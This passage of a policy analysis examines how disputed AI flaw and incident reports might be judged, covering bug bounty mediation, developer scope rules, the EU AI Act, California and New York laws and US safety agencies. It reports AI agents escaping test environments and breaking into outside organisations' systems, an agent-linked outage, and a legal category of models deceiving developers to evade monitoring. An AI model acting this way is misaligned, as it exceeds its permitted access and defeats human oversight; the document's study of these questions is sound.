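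The trial did not test confidential review either. OLMo is an open model, and the software recorded every prompt and answer for later publication, so nobody had to decide how to handle a claim when the decisive evidence was a log of other people's conversations.

Sven Cattell, who led both the proposal and the event, became more pessimistic about the standard. In the *Almanack* he wrote that developers' documentation was too fragmented and their evaluations too poor for the public to test models properly. He still favours disclosure programmes, but wants developers to agree on standard formats first and to accept that the evaluations can also be wrong.

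### Mediation on bounty platforms

Cattell and colleagues cite two bug bounty platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, as models for their panel. Such platforms have dealt with unhappy bug reporters for years, but the comparison overstates their authority, because they mostly persuade rather than rule.

Under HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, a reporter can object that a company's decision conflicts with industry standards or breaks a published commitment. One listed example is a company that removes a target from its scope because of the report it just received. HackerOne asks the company to try to resolve the dispute within three business days, then decides whether to press the company further. According to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, its mediators have backgrounds in security analysis and can recommend that a company reconsider. If HackerOne thinks a company has handled a report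 wrongly, it may pay the reporter from a discretionary fund.

The European platform Intigriti comes closer to a ruling. Its *Mediation and compensation process* bars former employees of the company and acquaintances of the person complaining from investigating the case. If the mediators side with the reporter, they propose a payment. If the company doesn't make a suitable offer within 30 days, Intigriti pays the reporter up to €100 for a minor problem and up to €1,000 for an exceptional one. It may suspend a company that loses more than five cases in a year.

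But Intigriti won't help change a decision that a report was explicitly out of scope, which is the decision a developer of AI models is most likely to make. It may suggest a bonus, at the company's discretion, if the report led the company to revise its scope or clarify its documentation. At DEF CON, a change to the documentation earned the main prize.

Bugcrowd allows challenges to scope. Its *Request a Response* permits two requests per report, addressed to Bugcrowd's staff or to the customer. Bugcrowd also tested an appeal procedure, described in *Making an Appeal on a Submission*, that sends the case to a different, more senior engineer. It tells reporters that the customer has the final say on whether to fix a problem.

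| Platform | Who reviews the dispute | Can a reporter contest a scope decision? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Its own mediation team | Yes | The reporter needs a positive reputation score and must ask within three months of the report's closure |
| Intigriti | An employee outside the team that first handled the report | No, if the exclusion was explicit | One payment per researcher and programme every 90 days |
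| Bugcrowd | Its own staff or the company | Yes | Two requests per report |

All three platforms employ the reviewers and earn their money from the companies under review. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in bug bounties, told TechTarget that it is "kind of misleading" to call this mediation, because a platform is unlikely to be firm with its own customers. That objection is hard to answer. Intigriti's willingness to pay losing cases itself is some evidence against it, but the payments are small, and the platform loses a customer if it suspends one. Moussouris also criticised the 20 per cent commission that HackerOne took on bounties, though HackerOne said that it had since changed its fees. HackerOne's reputation requirement also keeps out people who are reporting for the first time.

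### What AI developers agree to hear

Developers settle many disputes through their programmes' scope rules, before anyone looks at the evidence. In their 2026 comparison, Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic's form on HackerOne and Google's AI programme accept vulnerabilities in the companies' own systems. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three. It sends the fourth, in which the model produces content that breaks the rules, to separate channels.

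OpenAI takes vulnerability reports through a programme on Bugcrowd and reports of harmful content through its own form, although some problems fit both. The Bugcrowd programme allows public disclosure and some sharing with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found no such permission for the content form. Someone reporting dangerous advice from a chatbot would probably end up using the form, which is more private and leaves them without a bounty platform to complain to.

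These exclusions can be reasonable. A security team has no special skill in judging medical advice, and paying a bounty for every offensive sentence would bankrupt the programme or overwhelm it with reports. Microsoft's programme, as Cattell and colleagues described it in 2024, excluded prompt injection unless it reached other users' privileged information, which is defensible. But AI Village was right that the excluded harms tend to be the most difficult. It knew of nobody who had paid for reports of bias, although Cattell and colleagues mention a bounty that Twitter offered for bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

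Rejecting a report as out of scope doesn't settle whether its claim is true, so developers should state each time whether they dispute the behaviour or just won't handle it in that programme. HackerOne similarly advises its customers that if reporters keep requesting mediation about scope, the company probably needs to define its scope better.

### Choices a real panel would have to make

Cattell and colleagues say little about who would appoint the adjudicators. They suggest using the panels of outside experts that some policy proposals would set up to audit AI systems. Auditors would already know the system, which would save time. But a report of a flaw is often also a claim that the auditor missed something, and auditors should not judge complaints about their own work. It would be safer to have a standing list of experts, chosen by a body that includes both developers and outside researchers,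 and to assign them to cases in rotation. Intigriti's rule against former employees and acquaintances is a reasonable minimum.

No fixed group will have all the expertise it needs. The judges at DEF CON had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous, whether an answer was sound legal advice, and whether content that is taboo in one culture was harmful in another. They could consult lawyers on the spot, but they required reports in English because they struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. McGregor and colleagues think the judges coped partly because the participants were so alike. Shea-Blymyer concludes that a developer needs lawyers whether it wants to show that a model gives good legal advice or that it gives no legal advice. A small core of people who understand testing, with specialists added for particular cases, would probably work better than a large general panel.

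McGregor and colleagues go further and advise developers to prohibit any use for which they can't judge flaw reports. This is prudent if the model then refuses requests for such uses, but if it keeps answering them, the prohibition mainly protects the developer.

Deciding who should pay for cases is difficult because payment affects each party's incentives. Charging reporters would discourage people with good claims but no money. A developer that pays for every appeal has a reason to settle strong claims early, but also to prefer lenient experts if it has any say in choosing them. One workable rule would be that the developer pays when it loses and a common fund covers the other cases.

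McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, so a panel's workload depends on how many people appeal. Cattell and colleagues expect few appeals, as with CVE records. That may be optimistic, since McGregor and colleagues' panel sent back most of its 200 reports, and any rejection could be appealed. A panel could limit appeals by requiring the reporter to answer the developer's stated reason before it takes the case.

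It is also unclear whether rulings would bind anyone. Under the proposal, the panel can officially recognise a flaw and is supposed to ensure that its decisions take effect, but it cannot force a developer to act. For uses outside the card, most of its options are recommendations. A developer could agree by contract to accept the panel's finding on whether a flaw exists but still decide how to repair it. That division makes sense because retraining a model can be expensive and create new faults, and a panel that has seen 20 prompts is poorly placed to order it.

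Precedents would be of limited use because every card is different. A finding that one model breaks its developer's promise about legal advice doesn't apply to a model whose developer made no such promise. But rulings on method could carry over, such as how many different prompts a reporter needs or when a use counts as common. HackerOne already advises people who want mediation to mention similar reports that had different outcomes, which they can do only if they know about them. Farley asked for a worked example of a good report, and McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing successful reports and perhaps unsuccessful ones. Publishing rejected reports with reasons would probably help more, because most of the people at DEF CON made the same mistake at first.

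## Regulators under AI laws

A regulator can often make a developer hand over its logs, which an expert panel can't do, even though it can recognise a flaw in a model. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can demand records, order a company to keep them and fine it for giving false answers, and the company can ask a court to overturn the fine. California and New York have passed narrower laws, and members of the US Congress have proposed others.

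None of these laws sets up a procedure for deciding whether an alleged incident happened. They require companies to report certain incidents, so each company first judges for itself whether it has had one. A regulator considers that question only as part of deciding whether a company broke the law, for example by not reporting.

### What companies have to report

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff. The other covers the most powerful general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Reports about these models go to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models under *Article 88* of the Act. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York also apply to developers of the most powerful models.

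| Law | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that puts the system on the market | A national authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 or later in practice |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | The model's developer | The AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
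| California's SB 53 | The model's developer | The Office of Emergency Services, or another public authority in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The model's developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, only serious incidents must be reported. *Chapter IX*, a guide to this part of the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists the harms that make an incident serious: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

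The reporting duty for high-risk systems took effect on 2 August 2026, but it applies to little for now because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July, postponed the rules for most of these systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover has until 2 August 2028. The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, does not change the reporting duty but postpones the provision that defines which systems are high-risk. It also exempts most systems already on sale by those dates, unless their makers significantly change the design.

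National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for them: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

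SB 53 requires developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and the second is death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The amended RAISE Act is similar.

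These thresholds exclude many disputes. Even if all four duties had applied in December 2025 and Amazon had accepted the Financial Times's entire account, it probably would not have had to report the Kiro outage, since nobody was hurt and the cost dashboard came back. If the patient's stroke in the TruDi case had happened in Europe, it would have been serious enough to report, but the report would have had to go through the rules on medical devices, because the AI Act's reporting duty for AI in those devices covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

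### The company decides first

*Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident.

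That last phrase is less strict than it looks, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that the AI system led to, directly or indirectly. A company that believes its system played no part can argue that it never became aware of a serious incident, so the 15 days never started. The authorities could answer that the 15 days start when the company learns of the harm. Their reading makes better sense of "in any event", because otherwise the limit would add very little. The Act is clearer about deaths, which the company must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship.

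The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It released a draft and a reporting template nearly two months late, in *AI Act* (2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, companies could comment until 7 November, and the final version should apply from August 2026. The guidance can't override the Act, so a company could still argue for its own reading of the reporting deadline in court.

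A company that reports an incident must also investigate it without delay, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes. The national authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. These duties all depend on the report, so none of them arise if the company decides it has nothing to report.

In California and New York, too, the developer makes the first judgement. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public, which is an improvement on accepting them only from companies. But SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports and makes reviewing the public's optional. It gives the office no procedure for hearing both sides and deciding who is right. If the state's attorney general thinks a large developer has hidden an incident, he can sue for up to $1 million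 per violation, and a judge would then have to decide whether there was an incident to report. New York also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A better rule would start the reporting period when a company receives a credible allegation, and let the company include its denial in the report. Companies would object that they receive thousands of complaints, many of them invented, which is a good reason to limit the rule to alleged deaths and serious injuries. But the accused company should not decide alone whether the regulator hears about those allegations.

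### A disputed case under EU law

A regulator could still end up ruling on such a dispute. Suppose that in 2028 a company sells a tool, built on its own language model, that ranks job applicants. A woman who took a year off for cancer treatment learns that the tool ranked her near the bottom, and she believes it marks down people who have been ill. The company replies that the employer told the tool to penalise gaps in employment.

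The company must first decide whether to report. Discrimination that breaks EU law on fundamental rights can be a serious incident, and the definition includes indirect harm, so blaming the employer's settings is a weak reason not to report. The company could still sincerely conclude that the tool did nothing wrong and send no report.

The woman can't file the company's report for it, but she can complain. Because the company made both the tool and the underlying model, the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole authority over the case. If the company had built the tool on someone else's model, a national authority would normally handle the complaint, while the AI Office would remain responsible for the model. The two regulators might then each hold part of the evidence, as would the two companies.

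The AI Office has an online complaint tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The woman could also persuade a national authority to ask the AI Office to take her case. The AI Office has up to four months to tell that authority whether it will take the case. The Omnibus sets no such deadline for answering a complaint she files herself.

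The AI Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it can ask for information before that. A company may decline a simple request, though it risks a fine if it answers falsely. It has to obey a formal decision requiring information. If it refuses, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover for every day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day.

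The authority's most useful power in this case may be to order the company to retain data and documents. If the woman learned of her ranking after three months and a national authority then waited four more months for an answer, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have passed, and the logs could already be gone. An order on the day of her complaint would prevent that.

Officials can also order the company to give them access to the tool and explain how it works. They could then submit the woman's application with and without the missing year, do the same with other people's applications, and compare the rankings. If the gap mattered only when the employer had asked for a penalty, the company's defence would be much stronger. An outsider could hardly run this test. The AI Office may appoint outside experts to help, and its inspectors can search premises and question staff. But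 the search power covers only premises in the EU, so officials would have to formally demand any records that exist only in an office in California.

Before ruling against the company, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings and the remedies it is considering. The company can respond, and can see the AI Office's file except for internal documents and other people's confidential information. The AI Office then either decides that the company broke the Act, and may fine it, or closes the case. It must publish its decision either way, so a wrongly accused company gets a formal document that clears it, which the AI Incident Database's rules don't clearly provide.

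The case could also end without a ruling. If the company offers commitments that would bring it into line with the Act, such as no longer penalising gaps in employment, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. This would help future applicants sooner than a long case, but it would leave undecided whether the tool discriminated against the current applicant.

Even a decision against the company might not settle her claim, because the AI Office rules on whether the company complied with the Act. To find that the company should have reported, the Office would have to conclude that a serious incident had probably occurred. But the Office might find it easier to prove that the company had tested the tool badly, and it could fine the company for that without deciding what happened to her application. She has no right under the Omnibus to see the file or respond to the company's defence,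 and any fine goes into the EU budget.

The company has much better rights. It can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A national judge may have to approve a search, but only the EU court can review whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

### Agents that left their test environments

The dispute in the Commission's first big inquiries is over whether the AI Act covers the events under investigation. The inquiries concern the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and a similar escape in the summer of 2026, when an Anthropic model under test broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The companies disclosed these events themselves, so nobody disputes that they happened.

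Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies.

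By 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisations in the EU.

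Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers models that escape during testing. The companies would have a good textual argument that it does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which accompanies *Article 75*, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Because both incidents happened during tests, legal experts have questioned whether the Commission has authority over them.

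The sources who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another way to apply the law, which is to treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument is stronger for a model already on the market, because the exclusion covers only the period before release. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to show that a developer's duties for its released models extend to how it tests the next one. Extending those duties is sensible policy, since an agent that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. But a regulator shouldn't fine a company for conduct that the text of the law appears to exclude.

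Only someone with the authority to interpret the Act can settle this argument, so more logs or a panel of engineers would not be enough. If the companies contest the Commission's reading, the EU court will decide. California's law might not have required a report either. Nobody died or was injured in the known accounts, and a developer could argue that the agents' behaviour in a security test did not materially increase a catastrophic risk.

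### How the Commission would hear the companies

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for cases about general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information before opening proceedings. It can also demand access to a model, even more access than the developer's own employees have, and require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do.

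Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. The Commission can choose experts from a standing list or directly from its Scientific Panel, whose members include academics and independent researchers. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 experts and held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

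The Scientific Panel is a little like the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues wanted for disputed flaws, but it only advises, and the Commission decides whether a company broke the law. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office an alert, which allows the Commission to demand information and evaluate a model. Members can also ask the Commission to request information if at least a third of them agree.

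A developer has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings the Commission makes against it. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting evidence. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file unredacted, provided they keep the contents from their client. This is a good way to handle secret evidence, and a panel on AI flaws could copy it to let a reporter's lawyer or expert examine the developer's confidential data.

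People who complain have far fewer rights. If a complaint from a company that builds on a developer's model led to the proceedings, the Commission must let that company comment before closing the case. The regulation gives no such right to a user who was harmed or an organisation whose systems an agent attacked. Hugging Face could offer evidence, but it would have no formal right to be heard before the Commission dropped a case about the attack on it.

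In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a prima facie breach, meaning one that seems likely on first examination. The measures could include keeping a model off the market. Urgent warnings can't wait for a final ruling, but that step could cost a developer a lot of money based on evidence it has had little time to answer, so the Commission should use it only when waiting would clearly be more dangerous.

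### Proposals in Washington

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Commission's procedure. On 18 June 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in Congress introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the bill would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws. The programme would support common definitions, technical standards and a national database.

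An amended text of H.R. 9333 from the House Science Committee (2026) would have NIST bring together industry, academics, civil society and federal agencies to define terms such as vulnerability, accident and failure. Agreed definitions would prevent some disputes, but the bill would not create a body to rule on contested reports.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026) followed a week later. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, it would require developers of certain models to report to a federal official, called "the Secretary" in the bill, within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a reportable incident had happened. "Reasonably believed" is a better test than certainty because a court can ask what a sensible company would have concluded from the same evidence, although the developer would still be the first to apply it.

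The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards are set. The commitments follow an accord the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

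An auditor with access to a company's systems could check facts that an outsider can't, such as whether an agent asked for approval before deleting a database. But the announced terms give an injured user no way to bring a case and the auditors no authority to rule against a company that denies the user's claim. The auditors may usefully find that a company handles complaints badly in general without deciding whether a particular complaint was true.

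### What regulators do well and badly

The best argument for regulators is that they can get evidence from companies that don't want to give it. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". A company that doesn't cooperate therefore risks a fine even if it wins the main dispute. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises developers to prepare for such requests with legal review and accuracy checks, which suggests that the threat of fines is already changing how companies answer. Before the Commission had these powers, it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June.

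A regulator also has a public mandate, and the people it accuses can appeal. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET calls for mandatory reports from companies and voluntary ones from the public, all sent to an independent outside body. It also calls for a separate agency to investigate the causes of major incidents and recommend improvements. That agency would come closer to settling questions of fact than anything in H.R. 9333 or the accord, because it could concentrate on what happened instead of whether to fine someone.

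*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine safety-critical industries and finds that few incident reporting systems aim both to help people learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two aims often require opposite designs. It suggests a confidential system for learning and a separate one through which members of the public could trigger an audit. This is sensible, though a disputed claim may need to move from the first system to the second if the company's account proves false.

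McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, doubts that governments are ready to collect harm reports. He notes that the EU and California require reports of only the most serious incidents, and that neither yet has the infrastructure to collect, analyse and share them at scale. Because companies fear lawsuits, he advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where political resistance is lower and governments already know how to handle reports, and to expand later. That order is practical, but it would leave out the woman with the low ranking and the patient in Texas for years, and people reporting security incidents already have the most places to do so.

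Expertise is a concern, but probably not the decisive one. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety some time before its enforcement powers took effect. They can't study every chatbot complaint, but they can borrow experts for the few cases that matter most. National authorities may be worse off, and the Commission has warned that enforcement depends on governments giving them enough resources.

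Regulators are slow, too. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and in early December the Commission was still reading the companies' answers. Some of that delay was unavoidable because the Commission's powers began only in August and the legal question is hard. But five months is too long for someone deciding whether a product is safe to use. An incident database or a coordinator could publish the companies' admissions within days, without first deciding which law applied.

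The rules can also change before anyone has used them. The Omnibus gave companies that make hiring tools and other listed high-risk systems another 16 months to comply. The EU is also under pressure from President Trump, who threatened it with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law, according to The Next Web. Tech Policy Press reported that researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use the AI Office's new powers "with confidence and resolve". If the Commission opens cases against two of America's best-known AI companies, it will have to decide them while the US government is threatening to retaliate.

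## How product, transport and cyber safety agencies treat contested reports

The EU's AI Office has yet to close a contested case, but American safety agencies have decades of practice with disputed reports about toys, cars and aircraft. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes a complaint about a product unless somebody shows within about three weeks that it is wrong. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes companies report crashes involving automated driving before anyone has established whether the automation caused them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) often spends a year or more looking for a probable cause, and nobody can use its conclusion as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined major hacking incidents in a similar way until the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

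### Complaints about products

Congress ordered the CPSC to build a public complaints database in 2008, after recalls of cribs, lead-painted toys and toys with loose magnets that injured children who swallowed them. Until then the CPSC could seldom name a product before a recall, because the law gave manufacturers considerable control over what the agency released. The database, SaferProducts.gov, opened in March 2011 and accepted reports of injuries or of a risk of injury. By June 2016 it held 29,023 reports, 31 per cent of which described an injury, according to Consumer Federation of America's *SaferProducts.gov* (2016).

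The person who files a report need not have seen the accident, but has to give a name and address, identify the manufacturer and affirm that the report is true as far as they know. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database* (2023), then sets this timetable:

1. Within five business days, where practicable, the CPSC sends the report to the manufacturer. It withholds the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to share it.
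2. The manufacturer can comment, ask the CPSC to remove trade secrets, or claim that the report is materially inaccurate.
3. The CPSC publishes the report by the tenth business day after sending it, with the manufacturer's comment if the manufacturer wants that.
4. If a claim of inaccuracy arrives before publication, the CPSC holds the report back for up to five more days while it decides.
5. If it finds an inaccuracy after publication, it has seven business days to remove the information, correct it or add to it.

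The CPSC acts on a mistake only if it is material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021) defines materially inaccurate information as false or misleading information important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision making about the product. Whoever claims an inaccuracy bears the burden of proof. They must identify the exact passage, supply evidence and state the correction they want, and the CPSC must tell them its decision. Where possible, the CPSC should correct a report instead of leaving it out. Anyone can also challenge a manufacturer's comment under the same test, so a parent, for example, can object to a false denial.

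This is much more than the AI Incident Database offers a company it names. But the CPSC does not publish claims of inaccuracy alongside reports, and it has no equivalent of the CVE list's DISPUTED tag, so readers can't tell that a manufacturer disputes a report unless the manufacturer also files a comment.

### How the claims turned out

GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011), a review by Congress's audit office, covers the database's first four months. Manufacturers made 223 claims of inaccuracy. The CPSC accepted 149 of them in full and 18 in part, and rejected 43. The remaining 13 were presumably still pending.

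Manufacturers' success rate is high mainly because 119 of their 149 successful claims showed only that the report named the wrong company. Excluding those, 30 claims succeeded in full and 43 failed. In 14 successful claims, the report had described no harm or risk, as with a garden tractor that kept stopping. The CPSC agreed in only five that the report failed to show that the product was the source of the problem. One of the five involved a gas leak that a customer had blamed on a stove, until a technician traced it to a loose pipe. Of the 43 rejected claims, 35 failed because the manufacturer had not proved its point, though it could try again with more evidence.

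The CPSC published 145 of the disputed reports within the ten-day limit that then applied, and it had ruled on the claims about 133 of them by the same deadline. The other 12 went public before the CPSC had decided whether they were accurate. Manufacturers complained that this could damage their reputations, and Congress added the five-day delay in August 2011.

The CPSC's workload from disputed reports has stayed manageable. Its *Supporting Statement*, prepared in 2026 to renew its permission to collect the reports, estimates 10,078 reports, 2,584 manufacturers' comments and 191 claims of inaccuracy a year. That is about two claims for every hundred reports, compared with four in 2011. The rate may have fallen partly because companies can now register their brand names, which helps the CPSC send a report to the right firm. The agency expects the claims to take half of one employee's year,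 at about $440 per claim.

A database of AI complaints would probably have even more trouble with reports that blame the wrong company. A user may blame OpenAI for an answer that came from another company's product, or blame a shop for a fault in the model behind its chatbot. Ten days is plenty of time to identify the right company, or to show that a product was not on sale on the date in the report.

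Manufacturers have little time to dispute the cause of a reported harm. One told GAO that it might have to get the product back from the customer and have a laboratory test it. An AI company could work faster if it had the conversation logs, but if they had expired, it could hardly meet the burden of proof. The CPSC's database also accepts only reports of bodily harm, so an AI incident database with the same rule would exclude a report from a woman whose job application an AI tool had wrongly marked down.

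### Company Doe

The first company to sue the CPSC over the database did so under the pseudonym "Company Doe". According to the appeal court's opinion, reproduced in the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2014), a local government agency had submitted a report attributing an infant's death to the company's product. The company objected that the report was confusing and contradicted itself. The CPSC cut the passages it agreed were inaccurate and offered several new versions, but the two sides could not agree on one. When the CPSC signalled that it would publish the report, the company sued.

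The district judge heard the entire case in secret. In July 2012 he ruled that the report was materially inaccurate and did not describe a harm "relating to the use" of the product, which the law requires. He permanently barred the CPSC from publishing it. Three months later he released his opinion with the company's redactions, which removed nearly all the facts and expert testimony.

The CPSC appealed but dropped its appeal in December 2012. Three consumer groups continued to appeal, contesting only the secrecy. In April 2014 the appeal court ordered the judge to unseal the whole case and found that he should not have let the company sue under a pseudonym. Public Citizen's *Injury to Corporate Reputation Not Enough to Justify Sealing Court Case* summarizes the ruling in its title, from the winning side's perspective. The following month the company identified itself as Ergobaby, which makes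 baby carriers.

Ergobaby thus kept the report out of the database, but the public still learned of the accusation. Consumer Federation of America, one of the three groups, welcomed the decision because companies could no longer fight every report in secret. That is a benefit, but the decision also means that a company with a good case has to publicise an accusation to suppress it. Few will think that worthwhile, and by 2016 nobody else had sued.

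The ruling on the report itself should worry anyone who wants to copy the database, because the CPSC had negotiated over the wording and still meant to publish a report about a child's death that a judge found misleading. Readers most need to see reports of deaths, but mistakes in those reports also do companies the most damage. An AI database could reasonably allow a longer delay before publishing them, provided it warned users at once if other people might be in danger.

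### Crash reports that leave out the question of cause

The judge in Ergobaby's case had to decide whether a harm was related to a product. NHTSA avoids that question when it collects crash reports. Its Standing General Order covers vehicles with automated driving systems, which can drive without a human, and vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. NHTSA says the order's third and current amendment took effect on 16 June 2025.

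A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough, for example because somebody died or an airbag inflated. The report is due within five days of the company learning of the crash. Because of the 30-second window, the company can't avoid reporting on the grounds that the software switched itself off just before the collision. It must report even if it believes the other driver was entirely to blame.

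This rule works well when a company denies responsibility, because a log can show whether the system was on. A similar rule for AI agents might require a report whenever an agent changed a live system shortly before a long outage. If the Kiro outage was serious enough to count, Amazon would then have had to report it whether or not it blamed the engineer.

The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA include many crashes that the automation did not cause, such as a robotaxi that another car hits from behind. In the first batch, which ran from July 2021 to mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. This is weak evidence that its cars were more dangerous, because Tesla had many of them on the road and they sent crash data back automatically, while other makers often had to wait for a complaint.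 Companies also got basic facts wrong. NHTSA found that some had reported driver assistance as automated driving and the other way round, and it now sorts the crashes by which system was engaged.

A duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete report either. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could establish that the reports were incomplete without deciding who caused the first collision.

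Disputes about cause come later, if NHTSA investigates a possible defect. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They describe how carmakers exploited unclear rules in past investigations. The companies denied that defects existed, answered questions in confusing language and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the faults NHTSA had identified.

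Tesla and NHTSA were able to act on a safety problem without agreeing about it. After a two-year investigation of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, NHTSA argued that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla did not accept the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to update their software. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Drivers got a partial fix much sooner than they would have if the two had first fought over the cause in court. The risk with such a deal is that a company that doesn't believe there is a problem may not try hard to solve it.

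### Probable cause without legal blame

The NTSB investigates accidents, decides on a probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot order a recall or fine anyone. It can subpoena evidence, but the companies involved seldom resist providing it because they usually want to take part in the investigation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) invites organisations to join an investigation as parties if their staff or products were involved in the accident and they can supply technical experts. Lawyers, insurers and people who represent claimants can't be parties. The parties help collect and examine the evidence, and each can submit its own proposed findings. NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the Board's members vote on the probable cause.

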